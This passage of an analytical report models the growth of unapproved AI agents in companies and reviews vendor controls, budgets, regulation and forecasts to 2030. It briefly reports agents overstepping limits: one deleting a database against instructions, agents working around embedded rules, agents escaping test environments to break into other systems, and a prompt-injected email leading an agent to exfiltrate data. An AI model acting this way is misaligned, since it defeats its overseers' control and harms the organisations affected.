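At 5% growth a month, the number of unapproved tools doubles in about 14 months (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05 = 14.2). At the higher retirement rate of 15% a month, it levels off at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 tools per employee, still ten times the ordinary level. To get back to one tool per employee by removal alone, the company would have to retire 60% of its unapproved tools every month. Canale and Soulis therefore argue that companies also need to limit how many tools people and agents create.

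The number of unapproved tools can grow tenfold even if agents create nothing unprompted. If σ is zero and the company retires 5% of the tools each month, the stock settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.05, which is also 10. This follows from the assumption that people build tools with agents ten times as fast as they used to acquire them. The argument for many more unapproved tools therefore depends on ρ, and only the argument for endless growth depends on σ.

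### What is known about the rates

There is good evidence that people now build much more software with agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted about 4,900 publicly available agent tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of new connectors that showed signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% to 62%. The true share could be higher, because Stein's method detects only labelled help. However, a single labelled edit was enough for a connector to count.

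The increase has affected GitHub, where developers publish most of this code. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that GitHub began preparing in October 2025 for ten times its existing capacity, and by February 2026 had decided it needed thirty times. In August 2026, Amplifying (2026) found visible signs of an agent in 21% of the 600 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to code).

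Most of this probably belongs to ρ rather than σ, because a person asked for the work. Stein treats tools that an AI both conceives and builds as a future possibility. Even an agent that opens a Cloudflare account usually does so for someone who wants an application online. We also can't tell from public data how many tools lack company approval, since approved and secret projects look the same on GitHub.

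Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they do not claim that any company has crossed the threshold. For φ, a rough figure is 25.5%, the share of deployed agents in Gravitee's survey that could create other agents and give them tasks, according to Claw Times, citing VentureBeat. But the same article also says that a quarter of companies have such agents, which is a different claim. φ may also be much lower than this figure because the model defines it as a share of all tools, including simple scripts.

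If 25% of the tools were agents (φ = 0.25), matching the illustration would require each agent to create a lasting tool that nobody asked for about once every two and a half months (σ = 0.4). That doesn't sound impossible for an agent that runs every day with permission to write scripts. If only 5% of the tools were agents, each would have to create two a month, which is harder to believe.

Even σ and φ may not be enough to predict growth, because the model assumes that φ stays the same. Suppose a company has 100 unapproved tools, including 25 agents that together create ten new tools a month. If nine of the ten are simple scripts, the company gains only one agent a month. At a 5% monthly retirement rate, it loses an average of 1.25, so the number of agents shrinks, and growth will stop unless people keep adding agents. To know whether it has crossed the threshold, a company should therefore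 count the agents its agents create, which are probably far fewer than the scripts.

How fast agent-created resources accumulate also depends on how long they last. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents created 80% of new databases on its Neon service by October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. They also created 97% of database branches, which are copies for testing and development. These figures come from one supplier and are shares, not totals. Databricks also describes the branches as ephemeral. If an agent creates a hundred test copies in the morning and deletes them all by evening, they don't increase the number that exist the next month.

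There is also some evidence against a hidden population of agents. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. People at 26 of them described unapproved AI use, which one interviewee called "just chat", but none reported unapproved agents.

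This weakens the idea that unapproved agents were already everywhere in early 2026, but infrastructure operators are more tightly regulated than most companies, and some had switched off agent features. The interviewees could also have missed some agents. One said that staff had built their own AI systems for searching documents, and that IT found out only when the staff wanted to share them. In the Token Security survey, by contrast, most respondents had found an agent or workflow they hadn't known about.

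### What could stop the growth

The model is linear, so each agent creates tools at the same rate whether the company has ten agents or ten thousand. Under that assumption, growth is exponential once σφ exceeds δ. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a real company would run into limits the model leaves out, including employees' attention, computing budgets and the supply of useful tasks.

Computing budgets were already a limit by mid-2026. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that one employee ran up more than $150,000 in AI costs in a month, and that Uber now limits each employee to $1,500. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also introduced limits. In November, *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) reported that Apple had reduced its own.

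If φ were 25%, about 28 of the 112 tools per employee at the five-year level would be agents. Splitting Uber's limit among them would give each agent about $54 a month and leave nothing for the employee's own work. That may be enough for an agent that sorts invoices once a week, but not for one that writes software all day. But a company's limit doesn't cover an employee's personal account or a model that runs on her laptop, and falling prices would let the same budget support more agents.

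Ordinary scripts cost almost nothing to keep, so spending limits won't remove the ones that already exist. Limited attention won't remove them either. An employee with 112 tools would forget most of them, and a tool counts as retired in the model once people abandon it, but an abandoned script with a working password is still a security risk. The number of tools in use could therefore level off while the number of forgotten ones with access to company data kept rising.

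### Agents that remove debt

Agents could also do the tedious work of finding and removing old tools. For example, an agent could search months of logs to find which program last used an old cloud key, ask its owner whether the program still needs the key, and prepare the change. In the model, this raises δ, possibly while other agents raise ρ and σ.

Finding more tools could make a large difference. Canale and Soulis cite a security company's estimate, based on its own customers, that security teams can see about a third of the AI in their organisations. If a team retires 30% of the tools it can see each month and nobody abandons any, it retires only 10% of the total. In the illustration, agents add new tools at that same rate, so the tools people create keep accumulating. If agents helped the team see two-thirds of the tools, the same effort would retire 20% of the total each month, and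 the stock would settle at five tools per employee.

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent of this kind, which would continuously read the records that AI applications send to monitoring services and register any system missing from the company's list. This should work well for an application that a development team has connected to monitoring but never reported to security. It would not find a script that runs on an analyst's laptop and sends no records.

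Companies have been slower to use agents for fixing weaknesses than for catching intruders. IBM found that more than half of breached organisations used agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to find and fix known flaws (vulnerability management). It is unclear from IBM's announcement whether the 18% refers to all 602 organisations in its study or to the 456 that answered a follow-up in May 2026. The figure measures adoption, not how well agents do the job. δ has plenty of room to rise if the other 82% start using them.

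IBM also states that companies using AI and automation in security work cut the cost of a breach by almost $2 million on average. Some of that difference may come from the larger and better security teams at companies that buy these tools. The figure measures only the cost of breaches, so we can't tell from it whether agents reduced the number of weaknesses.

Suppliers and cloud customers left many known weaknesses in place for months or years, often when the fix was easy. Orca, which sells cloud security software, reports on the Cloud Security Alliance website that 99.9% of its alerts about AI software flaws with an available fix remained unpatched. That number may be misleading, because if alerts drop off the list once the flaw is fixed, almost all the remaining ones will be unpatched.

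Removing tools with an agent also requires more caution than building them. If an agent deletes a script that runs only once a year, people may not notice the mistake for months. A company will therefore want a person to approve many of the deletions, while an employee can let her agent build a new tool without asking anyone. Agents may reduce debt fastest where mistakes are easy to undo, for example where they can suspend an unused key for a month before deleting it.

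## New controls and outside pressure on agent deployment

Security teams may get some control over agents much sooner than they did over cloud storage, where Amazon took 17 years to reach its safest default. By the end of August 2026, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offered ways to list a company's agents, give each one its own account and limit what it could access. These controls work best for agents on the supplier's own platform, and many are off until an administrator turns them on. Companies also plan to spend more on security, but much of that spending is a response to attackers. The best-known government inquiries concern companies that develop AI and may not affect those that use it.

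### A list of the company's agents

Suppose the marketing manager builds an agent that answers customers' emails and runs it on Amazon's cloud. A registry is a central list of agents, with the owner and purpose of each. According to AWS, an administrator creates the registry and sets the approval rules. The manager submits an entry for her agent, and if a reviewer approves it, colleagues can find the agent by searching.

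This process mainly controls what colleagues can find, although it looks like an approval gate. It doesn't switch off an agent when the reviewer rejects its entry, so the marketing manager could probably keep using hers.

A registry that relies on people to submit entries will also miss the agents they would rather not declare. The version that AWS (2026) released on 31 August can detect some agents automatically. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, a copy of an AWS blog post, an administrator must first enable detection for the whole organisation and connect its accounts to the registry. New agents in those accounts then appear as draft entries, whether or not their builders wanted to declare them. Detection covers only agents that use Amazon's own hosting and gateway services, so it would miss one on an analyst's laptop, despite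 the post's claim that it "avoids shadow agents".

In the same post, the chief information officer of Southwest Airlines says that before the company adopted the registry, it had dozens of agents and tools scattered across its technology teams, with no shared record of them. Suppliers quote their happiest customers, so this example shows that a large company can use a registry but isn't evidence that many do.

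Microsoft describes its registry as an inventory of all the agents in an organisation, including those from other suppliers. Administrators with the right role can see it without a special licence. But Microsoft acknowledges that some older blueprints, the templates from which agents get their identities, may be missing from the inventory until someone registers them.

### A separate identity for each agent

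If the agent has its own identity, the security team can tell whether the marketing manager or her agent changed a customer's details, and can disable the agent without disabling her account.

Since 18 March 2026, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has automatically given each new agent its own identity. Companies can opt out for now, but Microsoft plans to require these identities for all new agents.

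Older agents keep their old accounts, which Microsoft's systems treat as ordinary application accounts. Microsoft has no tool to convert them, so a company has to build a replacement agent by hand, reconnect it to its data and watch it for 10 to 14 days before retiring the original. For agents that a business depends on every day, Microsoft advises waiting until it offers an automatic method. The most heavily used agents may therefore keep the weaker accounts longest. Similarly, Amazon's block on public storage became the default only for new buckets.

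New agents made with Agent Builder, a separate tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot, don't get an identity either, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*. A marketing manager with no technical training would probably use Agent Builder.

Amazon and Google also tie identities to their own hosting services. According to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*, Amazon automatically creates an identity for an agent on its hosting service, but a developer who runs the agent elsewhere has to create one by hand. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a developer using Google's hosting service chooses an agent identity when launching the agent. Otherwise the agent runs under a service account, an older type of non-human identity that several programs can share.

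An identity is also useful only if someone is responsible for it. Microsoft provides a template that transfers responsibility for an agent when its sponsor changes jobs or leaves. This could keep some agents from being abandoned, if the company using the agent sets it up beforehand.

### Credentials that expire

Google's agent identities make stolen credentials harder to use. *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) lists them among the features that became generally available in July. Google Cloud gives each agent a digital certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews it automatically. The agent uses the certificate to get access tokens. Google accepts a token only from an agent that holds the matching certificate, so its services reject a token that a thief has copied to another computer.

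This would not necessarily have stopped a theft like the one at Salesloft, where thieves used customers' tokens to get into their Salesforce accounts. When an agent connects to another company's service, that service decides what kind of key or token it accepts. Google can store the key securely, but a stolen copy still works if the service accepts a plain key from anyone who has it.

An agent's permissions also don't expire when its daily credential does. If a reviewer lets an agent read the customer list in March, Google keeps renewing the agent's certificate, and the agent can still read the list in December unless someone notices that it no longer needs access and removes the permission.

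### Settings and approved tool connections

Microsoft 365 administrators can also allow everyone, no one or particular groups to use agents. Microsoft allows everyone by default. Administrators can choose whether staff may install agents built by Microsoft, their own company or outside publishers.

Sharing needs a separate setting, because one employee's experiment can quickly become a company-wide tool. Topedia's *Admins can now restrict who can share Copilot Studio Lite agents* (2025) reports that, by default, everyone with access to Copilot Studio Lite could share an agent with the whole organisation. In October 2025, Microsoft let administrators restrict this.

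Anthropic's defaults vary with the risk. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, is on by default for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, though administrators can switch it off. Anthropic leaves it off for organisations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Cowork's built-in web browser is also off by default on Enterprise plans.

The most precise of these controls is an allowlist, a list of the only connections an agent may use. Suppose the administrator approves only the two connections the marketing manager's agent needs, her mailing tool and her calendar. If a malicious email tricks the agent into trying to send the customer list to a file-sharing site, the connection fails. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* describes allowlists for network addresses and desktop extensions. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*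 describes how administrators can also limit the actions within a connection, for example by letting the agent read a calendar but not change it. Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise* describes how one central settings file can limit commands, files and tool connections for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Allowlists work outside the agent, which makes them more reliable than written instructions. Replit's agent deleted a database after its user had told it to make no more changes. *Reimagine 2026*, an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, recommends setting security limits outside the agent because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*).

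An administrator's settings usually apply only to company accounts, though, and most AI users in Verizon's data had other accounts.

Strict settings can also make agents harder to find. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to block every agent identity in a company at once, but warns that teams may respond by building agents under generic application accounts. The security team would then have more trouble telling agents from other software. The setting that stops staff from connecting outside suppliers' agents also blocks ordinary applications.

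### What is on by default and what companies use

The table shows what applies before a customer changes anything.

| Supplier | Feature | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Separate identity for new Copilot Studio agents | On |
| Amazon | Separate identity for agents on its hosting service | On |
| Google | Separate identity for agents on its hosting service | Developer must choose it |
| Google | Protection against stolen tokens | On for agents with an identity |
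| Amazon | Automatic detection of agents | Off |
| Microsoft | Rules that block agents from logging in | None until an administrator creates them |
| Microsoft | Limits on who can use agents | None |
| Anthropic | Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans | On, except with HIPAA settings |
| Anthropic | Cowork's built-in browser on Enterprise plans | Off |

Suppliers have done more to identify agents by default than to restrict them. This is understandable, because giving an agent an identity rarely stops it from working, while blocking a connection often does. A company that keeps the default settings may therefore have better records of what its agents did but little power to stop them.

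Restrictions can also cost extra. Microsoft lets administrators view the registry without a special licence but charges for the rules that control agents' access. *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* describes how Microsoft automatically added these features in July and August 2026 for customers who already paid for certain subscriptions. Administrators still have to write the rules, and Microsoft recommends testing them first in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked.

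Suppliers' documentation doesn't show how many customers use these controls, but surveys suggest that use is well behind availability. IBM found that fewer than half of the breached organisations in its study were actively securing non-human identities. In the Cequence survey, a little over half of organisations required separate accounts for agents and enforced the rule. Both figures are for 2026, when some of these products had only just launched, so use may well rise quickly.

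### Whether the new money buys influence

Companies seem to be responding to news about AI attacks before they suffer one. In May 2026 the Ponemon Institute contacted the 602 breached organisations in IBM's study again, and 456 replied. IBM reports that 85% planned to increase security spending after learning about advanced AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the original study, 64% had planned an increase after their own breach.

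The gap may be smaller than it looks. Only 356 of the 456 organisations were aware of recent reports about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and IBM does not state which group the 85% refers to. It is probably the 356, since a company can't react to news it hasn't heard. In that case the number planning to spend more is:

0.85 × 356 ≈ 303, and 303 ÷ 456 = 66%

That is barely above 64%. If the figure refers to all 456, the number is 388 and the gap is real. Either way, all these organisations had already had a breach, and some may have counted the same planned increase in both surveys. The increases are also only planned, and finance departments sometimes cut them.

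Much of this money will probably go on defence against attackers. IBM also reports that three-quarters of organisations were rethinking how they used agents in their security operations, where agents help to catch intruders. Suppose a CISO gets an extra $300,000 and spends it on software that detects AI-written malware. The company may be safer, but she still doesn't know about the marketing manager's agent. If she instead hires two analysts who can review a new agent within a day, she has a say in new agents before they launch.

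Some of the planned spending is for AI that companies use themselves. According to IBM, more than half of organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after a breach, 88% more than the year before, which implies a share of under 30% around 2025. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) also lists AI governance among the priorities of UK organisations, 61% of which planned to spend more after a breach.

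The two purposes overlap, because reducing an agent's permissions protects the company from both outsiders and the agent's own mistakes. But after cloud adoption, security teams got larger budgets without regaining the power to refuse new tools, and IBM's figures contain no evidence that boards now intend to restore it.

More money also can't remove legal limits on monitoring staff. Pogorelec reports that 46% of respondents in the Trellix survey named privacy, legal and compliance restrictions on monitoring as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than named any other barrier.

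### CISOs' fear of personal liability

In the same survey, 92% of CISOs said their accountability for insider incidents had grown over the year, and 69% worried about their own liability. Trellix asked about insider incidents in general, not only those involving agents, but 78% of respondents counted agents and other machine identities as possible insiders.

Two US cases probably contribute to the worry. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a government investigation by concealing a breach. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Tim Brown, over allegedly misleading statements about the company's security, but it dropped the case in November 2025. Both cases were about what a security chief had disclosed or hidden, and neither suggests that a CISO would be personally liable just because another department launched an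 agent without telling her.

Fear of liability could still strengthen a CISO's position. It gives her a good reason to ask the head of marketing to accept the risks of using an agent in writing, as a senior official does for a US government system. A department head who has to sign may decide that the agent doesn't need access to the whole customer database.

It could also do the opposite. A CISO who expects to be blamed may refuse useful agents, which gives staff another reason to hide them. She may even avoid searching hard for hidden agents if she thinks that knowing about an unsafe one and failing to stop it would look worse than not knowing. Support from the board might help, but 74% of the CISOs said their board did not clearly understand the risk.

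### Guidance from CISOs

*CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) reports that more than 30 CISOs met weekly in 2026 to work out how companies should govern agents. CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026) summarizes their advice in five principles. The first is to treat agents as identities, each with an owner, permissions and logs. The others are to require stronger approval and monitoring for agents with more autonomy, to limit agents' access to sensitive data, to give departments a clear way to experiment safely, and to measure an agent's value as well as its risk.

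The toolkit turns these principles into a 90-day plan.

| Days | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1–30 | Form a governance team, list current AI use, define levels of risk, choose pilots |
| 31–60 | Finish the review process, set rules for logs and access, start the pilots |
| 61–90 | Review the pilots, approve the first agents for live use, connect them to security monitoring |

A 90-day plan is fast for a large company, but a department can launch an agent in an afternoon. The plan works well if agents haven't yet gone live. In a company that already has 50 of them, the step "approve initial production use cases" comes about three months too late, and deciding which agents to restrict or switch off is more urgent. The toolkit's list of current use is the right starting point, though it doesn't include a step for shutting anything down. CyberRisk Alliance offers subscribers a separate "kill switch"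 template.

According to Markovic, AWS's report found that some organisations still applied reviews designed for six-month IT projects to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it, which can defeat the purpose of the review.

Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, has a quicker approach, which asks whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers determines a risk level and a set of controls. Each question has two possible answers, so the bank needs only eight sets of controls, and reviewers could spend most of their time on the riskiest projects. No one has published a comparison of incident rates under this system and a slower one.

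### Regulators and insurers

The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate the two companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

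These inquiries target AI developers, not companies that use agents. A subpoena to Anthropic gives a retailer's CISO no new power over a marketing department that runs an unapproved agent. The inquiries could affect such companies indirectly if developers respond with stricter defaults, which would apply to all their customers at once.

Other rules apply to companies that use agents, some of which predate agents. The US bank regulator fined Capital One for moving to the cloud without properly assessing the risks, and a bank that deployed agents the same way could face a similar penalty. At a securities firm, an agent that messages clients through an unrecorded channel could break the same record-keeping rules as a banker who messages them on WhatsApp. In these industries, a CISO can tell a department that an agent would break the law, which is more persuasive than calling it risky.

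The EU's AI Act also requires companies that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assign people to oversee them and to keep logs for at least six months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements. An agent that answers marketing emails would usually fall outside the high-risk category, even if it could read every customer's record.

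Government advice covers more agents but is easier to ignore. Enterprise Security Tech describes guidance recommending that organisations keep a trusted registry of all active agents and give each only the access it needs. A CISO can cite the guidance when arguing with a department, but the department doesn't have to follow it.

Insurers could apply more direct pressure, because a company that wants cover has to accept their terms. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover claims such as injury and property damage, so the exclusions are weak evidence of what cyber insurers will demand.

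A cyber insurer could require a list of agents and a separate identity for each, much as insurers already ask about multi-factor authentication. The CISO could then tell the finance chief that the company might lose its cover over an unregistered agent. But a company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication and still have gaps in its use, which may be why multi-factor authentication did so poorly in Marsh's comparison with insurance claims. An answer about agents would have the same weakness if it came from a registry that lists only the agents the company knows about.

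## A forecast for agent deployment through 2030

By 2030 large companies will probably have better lists of their agents, but few security chiefs will have the final say over which ones go live. Many permissions will probably outlast the agents that needed them. These forecasts are based on what happened with cloud services and phones, adjusted for the ways agents differ. They could easily be wrong because they draw on only two past cases.

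### How to forecast from two cases

A forecaster first asks how often something happened in similar past cases, which gives the base rate, and then adjusts it for specific differences. Take the question of whether security teams regain the power to refuse a new technology. They did not clearly regain it with cloud services or with phones, so the record is none out of two. That doesn't make the chance zero. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

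(0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 25%

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, but cloud services and phones reached the same companies in the same years. If they count as one case, the rule gives one third.

When annual measurements of the same thing exist, the past rate of change is usually a better starting point for a forecast than a count of cases, though a trend can still reverse just before the deadline.

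### How earlier predictions turned out

In 2012, Gartner forecast that marketing chiefs would spend more on technology than IT chiefs by 2017. A year before the deadline, the forecast looked nearly right. chiefmartec's *Gartner shares latest data on enterprise marketing tech spend* calculated from Gartner's figures that marketing chiefs spent 3.2% of company revenue on technology, compared with 3.4% for IT chiefs. Gartner (2016) said marketing chiefs could outspend IT chiefs the next year.

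Marketing budgets then fell. Gartner (2017) surveyed 353 marketing executives and found that budgets had dropped from 12.1% of revenue to 11.3%, and technology's share of them from 27% to 22%. Marketing's technology spending was therefore about:

0.113 × 0.22 = 2.5% of revenue

The forecast almost certainly failed, because it would have come true only if IT chiefs had cut their own spending by more than a quarter in a year. Only 14% of the marketing executives surveyed in 2016 had expected cuts, so most of the people who ran these budgets were surprised too.

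Gartner also forecast that by 2020 a third of successful attacks on companies would hit their shadow IT, meaning systems the IT department hasn't approved, as Intelligent Tech Channels' *Gartner’s top ten strategies for security professionals* reports. To check this, investigators would have to record whether each system that attackers broke into was approved. Verizon's main categories, such as software flaws and phishing, don't include that information, so they can't be used to check the forecast.

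A third of breaches may not have been a high share for shadow IT. Cisco's *Gartner Report Says Shadow IT Will Result in 1/3 of Security Breaches* reported that over 98% of the cloud services at large companies were shadow IT. If attackers had chosen among all the cloud services at random, nearly all successful attacks would have been on shadow IT, although many attacks hit laptops and servers instead.

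Gartner's forecast about breaches shifting to phones was too vague to score as well.

Gartner's forecasts about agents have some of the same problems. According to Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024), Gartner expected 25% of enterprise breaches to come from the abuse of AI agents by 2028. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) kept the percentage and the date but changed the event to breaches through "agent-based attack surfaces", caused by poor machine identities and missing controls. A breach in which an intruder uses his own agent to exploit an ordinary software flaw might count under the first wording but not the second.

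In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that the share of companies' generative AI applications with at least five minor security incidents a year would rise from 9% in 2025 to 25% by 2028. This forecast is easier to check because it gives a starting point, although someone still has to decide what counts as minor.

### Whether companies will find all their agents

In June 2026, 47% of the security executives in Okta's survey were confident that they could identify all their agents. Other security practices give an idea of how fast that might change. The share of organisations that rely only on central login for Amazon's cloud rose by four points a year between 2024 and 2026. Datadog found faster progress in the automated systems that test and release software. Among organisations that run these on GitHub and connect them to Amazon's cloud, the share using only short-lived credentials rose from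 37% to 54% in the same two years, or 8.5 points a year. Three years at each pace gives:

47 + (3 × 4) = 59%

47 + (3 × 8.5) = 72.5%

Both figures are probably too high, because the number of agents to find is growing. The closest precedent is connected devices such as sensors and cameras, where the share of organisations with security standards covering all their projects fell by 14 points in two years. IT's oversight of phones was also still incomplete in 2024. These precedents justify subtracting about 12 points. Suppliers' registries now find some agents automatically, which justifies adding back about four. This gives a range of 51% to 65%, with a midpoint of 58%.

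The size of each adjustment is a judgement, so a range of 45% to 70% is safer. The figure has about a 75% chance of still being below 65% in June 2029.

Testing this forecast requires asking the same survey question again. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, apparently for the security company Illumio. 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. That 35-point difference in answers to differently worded questions is larger than the change three years of progress is likely to produce.

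### How many old permissions will still work

There seems to be no long record of how quickly companies remove agents' permissions, but there is one of how quickly they revoke leaked keys. *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) tracked working keys found in public code by GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such keys.

| Year found | Still working in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
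| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who cancel a leaked key seem to do so early or not at all. If 23% of the remaining keys disappeared every year, only 35% would be left after four years (0.77⁴), but 64% were. Comparing the 2025 keys with the 2022 keys gives a much slower loss after the first year:

1 − (64 ÷ 77)^(1/3) = 6% a year

The starting estimate is therefore that about 64% of keys found in 2026 will still work in early 2030. Agents could lower that share by helping to clean up old keys, but they also create keys that nobody remembers. Subtracting eight percentage points for cleanup and adding three for forgotten keys gives 59%, with a likely range of 45% to 70%. There is about an 80% chance that more than half will still work.

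A company with 1,000 active agent permissions today would have about 590 of them left in 2030 if they disappeared at the same rate. The rate could be higher, because deleting an agent with its own identity can also remove its access, or lower, because nobody has an urgent reason to cancel a permission that hasn't leaked. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

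This estimate applies only to permissions that work now. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 80,000 credentials in exposed private code servers and software stores, and only 10,000 of them still worked. Many credentials stop working, and those that still work when someone finds them may be unusually durable.

### Breaches through agents' credentials

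The starting point comes from IBM's study, because Verizon's announcement of its 2026 breach report gives no figure for break-ins through an agent's credentials or permissions. About 21% of the breached organisations in IBM's study had an AI-related breach, and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins caused 27% of those, which works out to 5.7% of breached organisations. Only some of these cases would have involved an agent. A third is a reasonable guess, which leaves about 2%.

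AI-related breaches rose from 13% to 21% of IBM's sample in a year. Verizon's 2029 report should cover breaches about two and a half years later than IBM's 2026 study did. If agent breaches kept growing at that pace, their share would be:

2% × (21 ÷ 13)^2.5 ≈ 6 to 7%

Such fast growth seldom lasts, and investigators may not recognise an agent's credentials when they see them, but companies are giving agents more access. A central estimate of 5% seems reasonable, with a likely range of 1% to 15% and a 20% chance of reaching 10%.

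Gartner's 25% looks too high. Even if every compromised connection in IBM's study had involved an agent, the same growth would give only about 19%. Agents' credentials would also have to overtake phishing, which accounted for 16% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report. The chance of reaching 25% by the 2029 report is perhaps 5%.

### Who will approve agents

SecureWorld reports that in the Cequence survey, security chiefs approve agent deployments at 15.8% of organisations, while chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of deployments. But at 67.8% of organisations, a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment. Security teams can often delay a deployment even when someone else decides whether to approve it.

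There is about a 15% chance that security chiefs will hold this authority at more than 30% of organisations by the end of 2029, which would require their share to almost double. The base rate for regaining the power to refuse is 25%. The forecast is lower because security chiefs' reporting lines hardly changed between 2010 and 2015, even as boards started paying attention, and because companies are now removing approvals. In the survey that Zorz describes, 70% let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier.

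The share of organisations that approve every agent will probably stay low too, partly because a company with more agents is more likely to have at least one that was not approved. If companies doubled their agents from 20 to 40, each agent's chance of going unapproved would have to fall from 9% to below 5% to keep Gravitee's figure at 14.4%. For the figure to reach 35%, that chance would have to fall to 2.6%. A figure below 35% at the end of 2028 is therefore about 85% likely.

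### Defaults, budgets and regulated industries

There is about a 40% chance that, by the end of 2030, at least two of Microsoft, Amazon and Google will by default require someone other than a new agent's builder to approve its connection to an outside service. Amazon took more than four years to turn its block on public storage from an option into the default. All three companies had agent controls by August 2026, so a similar delay would end in late 2030 or early 2031. Recent break-ins by agents make the change more likely, but it would also stop many useful agents from working on their first day.

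Security budgets will almost certainly grow, so the share spent on agents is more useful to forecast than the total. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. On average, they allocated 6% of their security budgets to AI-agent risk. For that share to reach 10% by the end of 2028, spending on agent risk must grow about 20% a year faster than the overall security budget.

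That would be easy if security teams had nothing else to pay for, but fixing software flaws will compete for the same money. Datadog found that the typical cloud service had 16 serious known flaws in November 2026, up from four in February, after AI models became good at finding them. The chance of reaching 10% is about 55%.

Regulated industries will probably improve their record-keeping before they reduce incidents. Nandakumara told Zorz that financial services were furthest ahead on accountability, because regulators in the UK and Australia expect a named person to answer for what AI does. Yet Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) reports incident rates of nearly 90% in finance and transport, and above 80% in every major industry. Shadow AI Watch (2026) puts the healthcare rate at 92.7%.

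Those rates include suspected incidents, so regulated companies may report more because they look harder for them. Criminals also have more reason to attack these companies. IBM (2026) found the highest concentration of AI-driven attacks in financial services and energy.

The fines over private messages are the best precedent, because securities firms had clear rules that their staff still ignored. Finance has about a 60% chance of leading other industries by at least ten points in naming an owner for every agent by the end of 2028, but only about a 30% chance of also reporting fewer incidents than average.

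### The eight forecasts

The likely range should contain the true figure about 80% of the time.

| Forecast and the data that would settle it | Date | Latest figure | Likely range | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 35% of organisations have full approval for all their agents, in a repeat of Gravitee's survey | December 2028 | 14% | 10–38% | 85% |
| Security chiefs approve agents at more than 30% of organisations, in a repeat of the Cequence survey | December 2029 | 16% | 10–33% | 15% |
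| Fewer than 65% of security executives are confident they can identify all agents, in Okta's survey | June 2029 | 47% | 45–70% | 75% |
| At least two of Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold back new agents' outside connections by default, according to their documentation | December 2030 | None | None | 40% |
| Agents' credentials or permissions are the way in for at least 10% of breaches, in Verizon's report | May 2029 | About 2%, estimated | 1–15% | 20% |
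| More than half of the leaked keys found in 2026 still work, in GitGuardian's report | March 2030 | 64% for 2022 keys | 45–70% | 80% |
| Agent risk gets at least 10% of security budgets, in a repeat of the Arkose survey | December 2028 | 6% | 6–17% | 55% |
| Finance leads other industries by at least 10 points in naming an owner for every agent, in a survey of 500 or more companies | December 2028 | None | 0–25 points | 60% |

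If a company stops publishing its figures, another source can replace them. That source must measure the same thing and either have at least 200 respondents or use a comparable technical measurement. If no source qualifies, the forecast is void.

A reader can grade the list with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it fails. Answering 50% to everything would average 0.25, so a higher average would mean the reasoning had made the forecasts less accurate than that.

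### What would make the forecasts wrong

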